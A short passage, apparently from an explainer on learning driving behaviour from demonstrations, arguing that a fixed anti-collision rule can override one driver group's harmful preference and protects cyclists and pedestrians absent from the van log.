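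A company can exclude a harmful goal without excluding the person who holds it. The Demolition driver also avoided leaving the road, and a van could respect that preference while a fixed rule against collisions overrode the driver's preference for them. Such a rule also protects people who gave no demonstrations. The van log contains demonstrations only from drivers, so cyclists and pedestrians have no group in the mixture, however many groups the learner finds.
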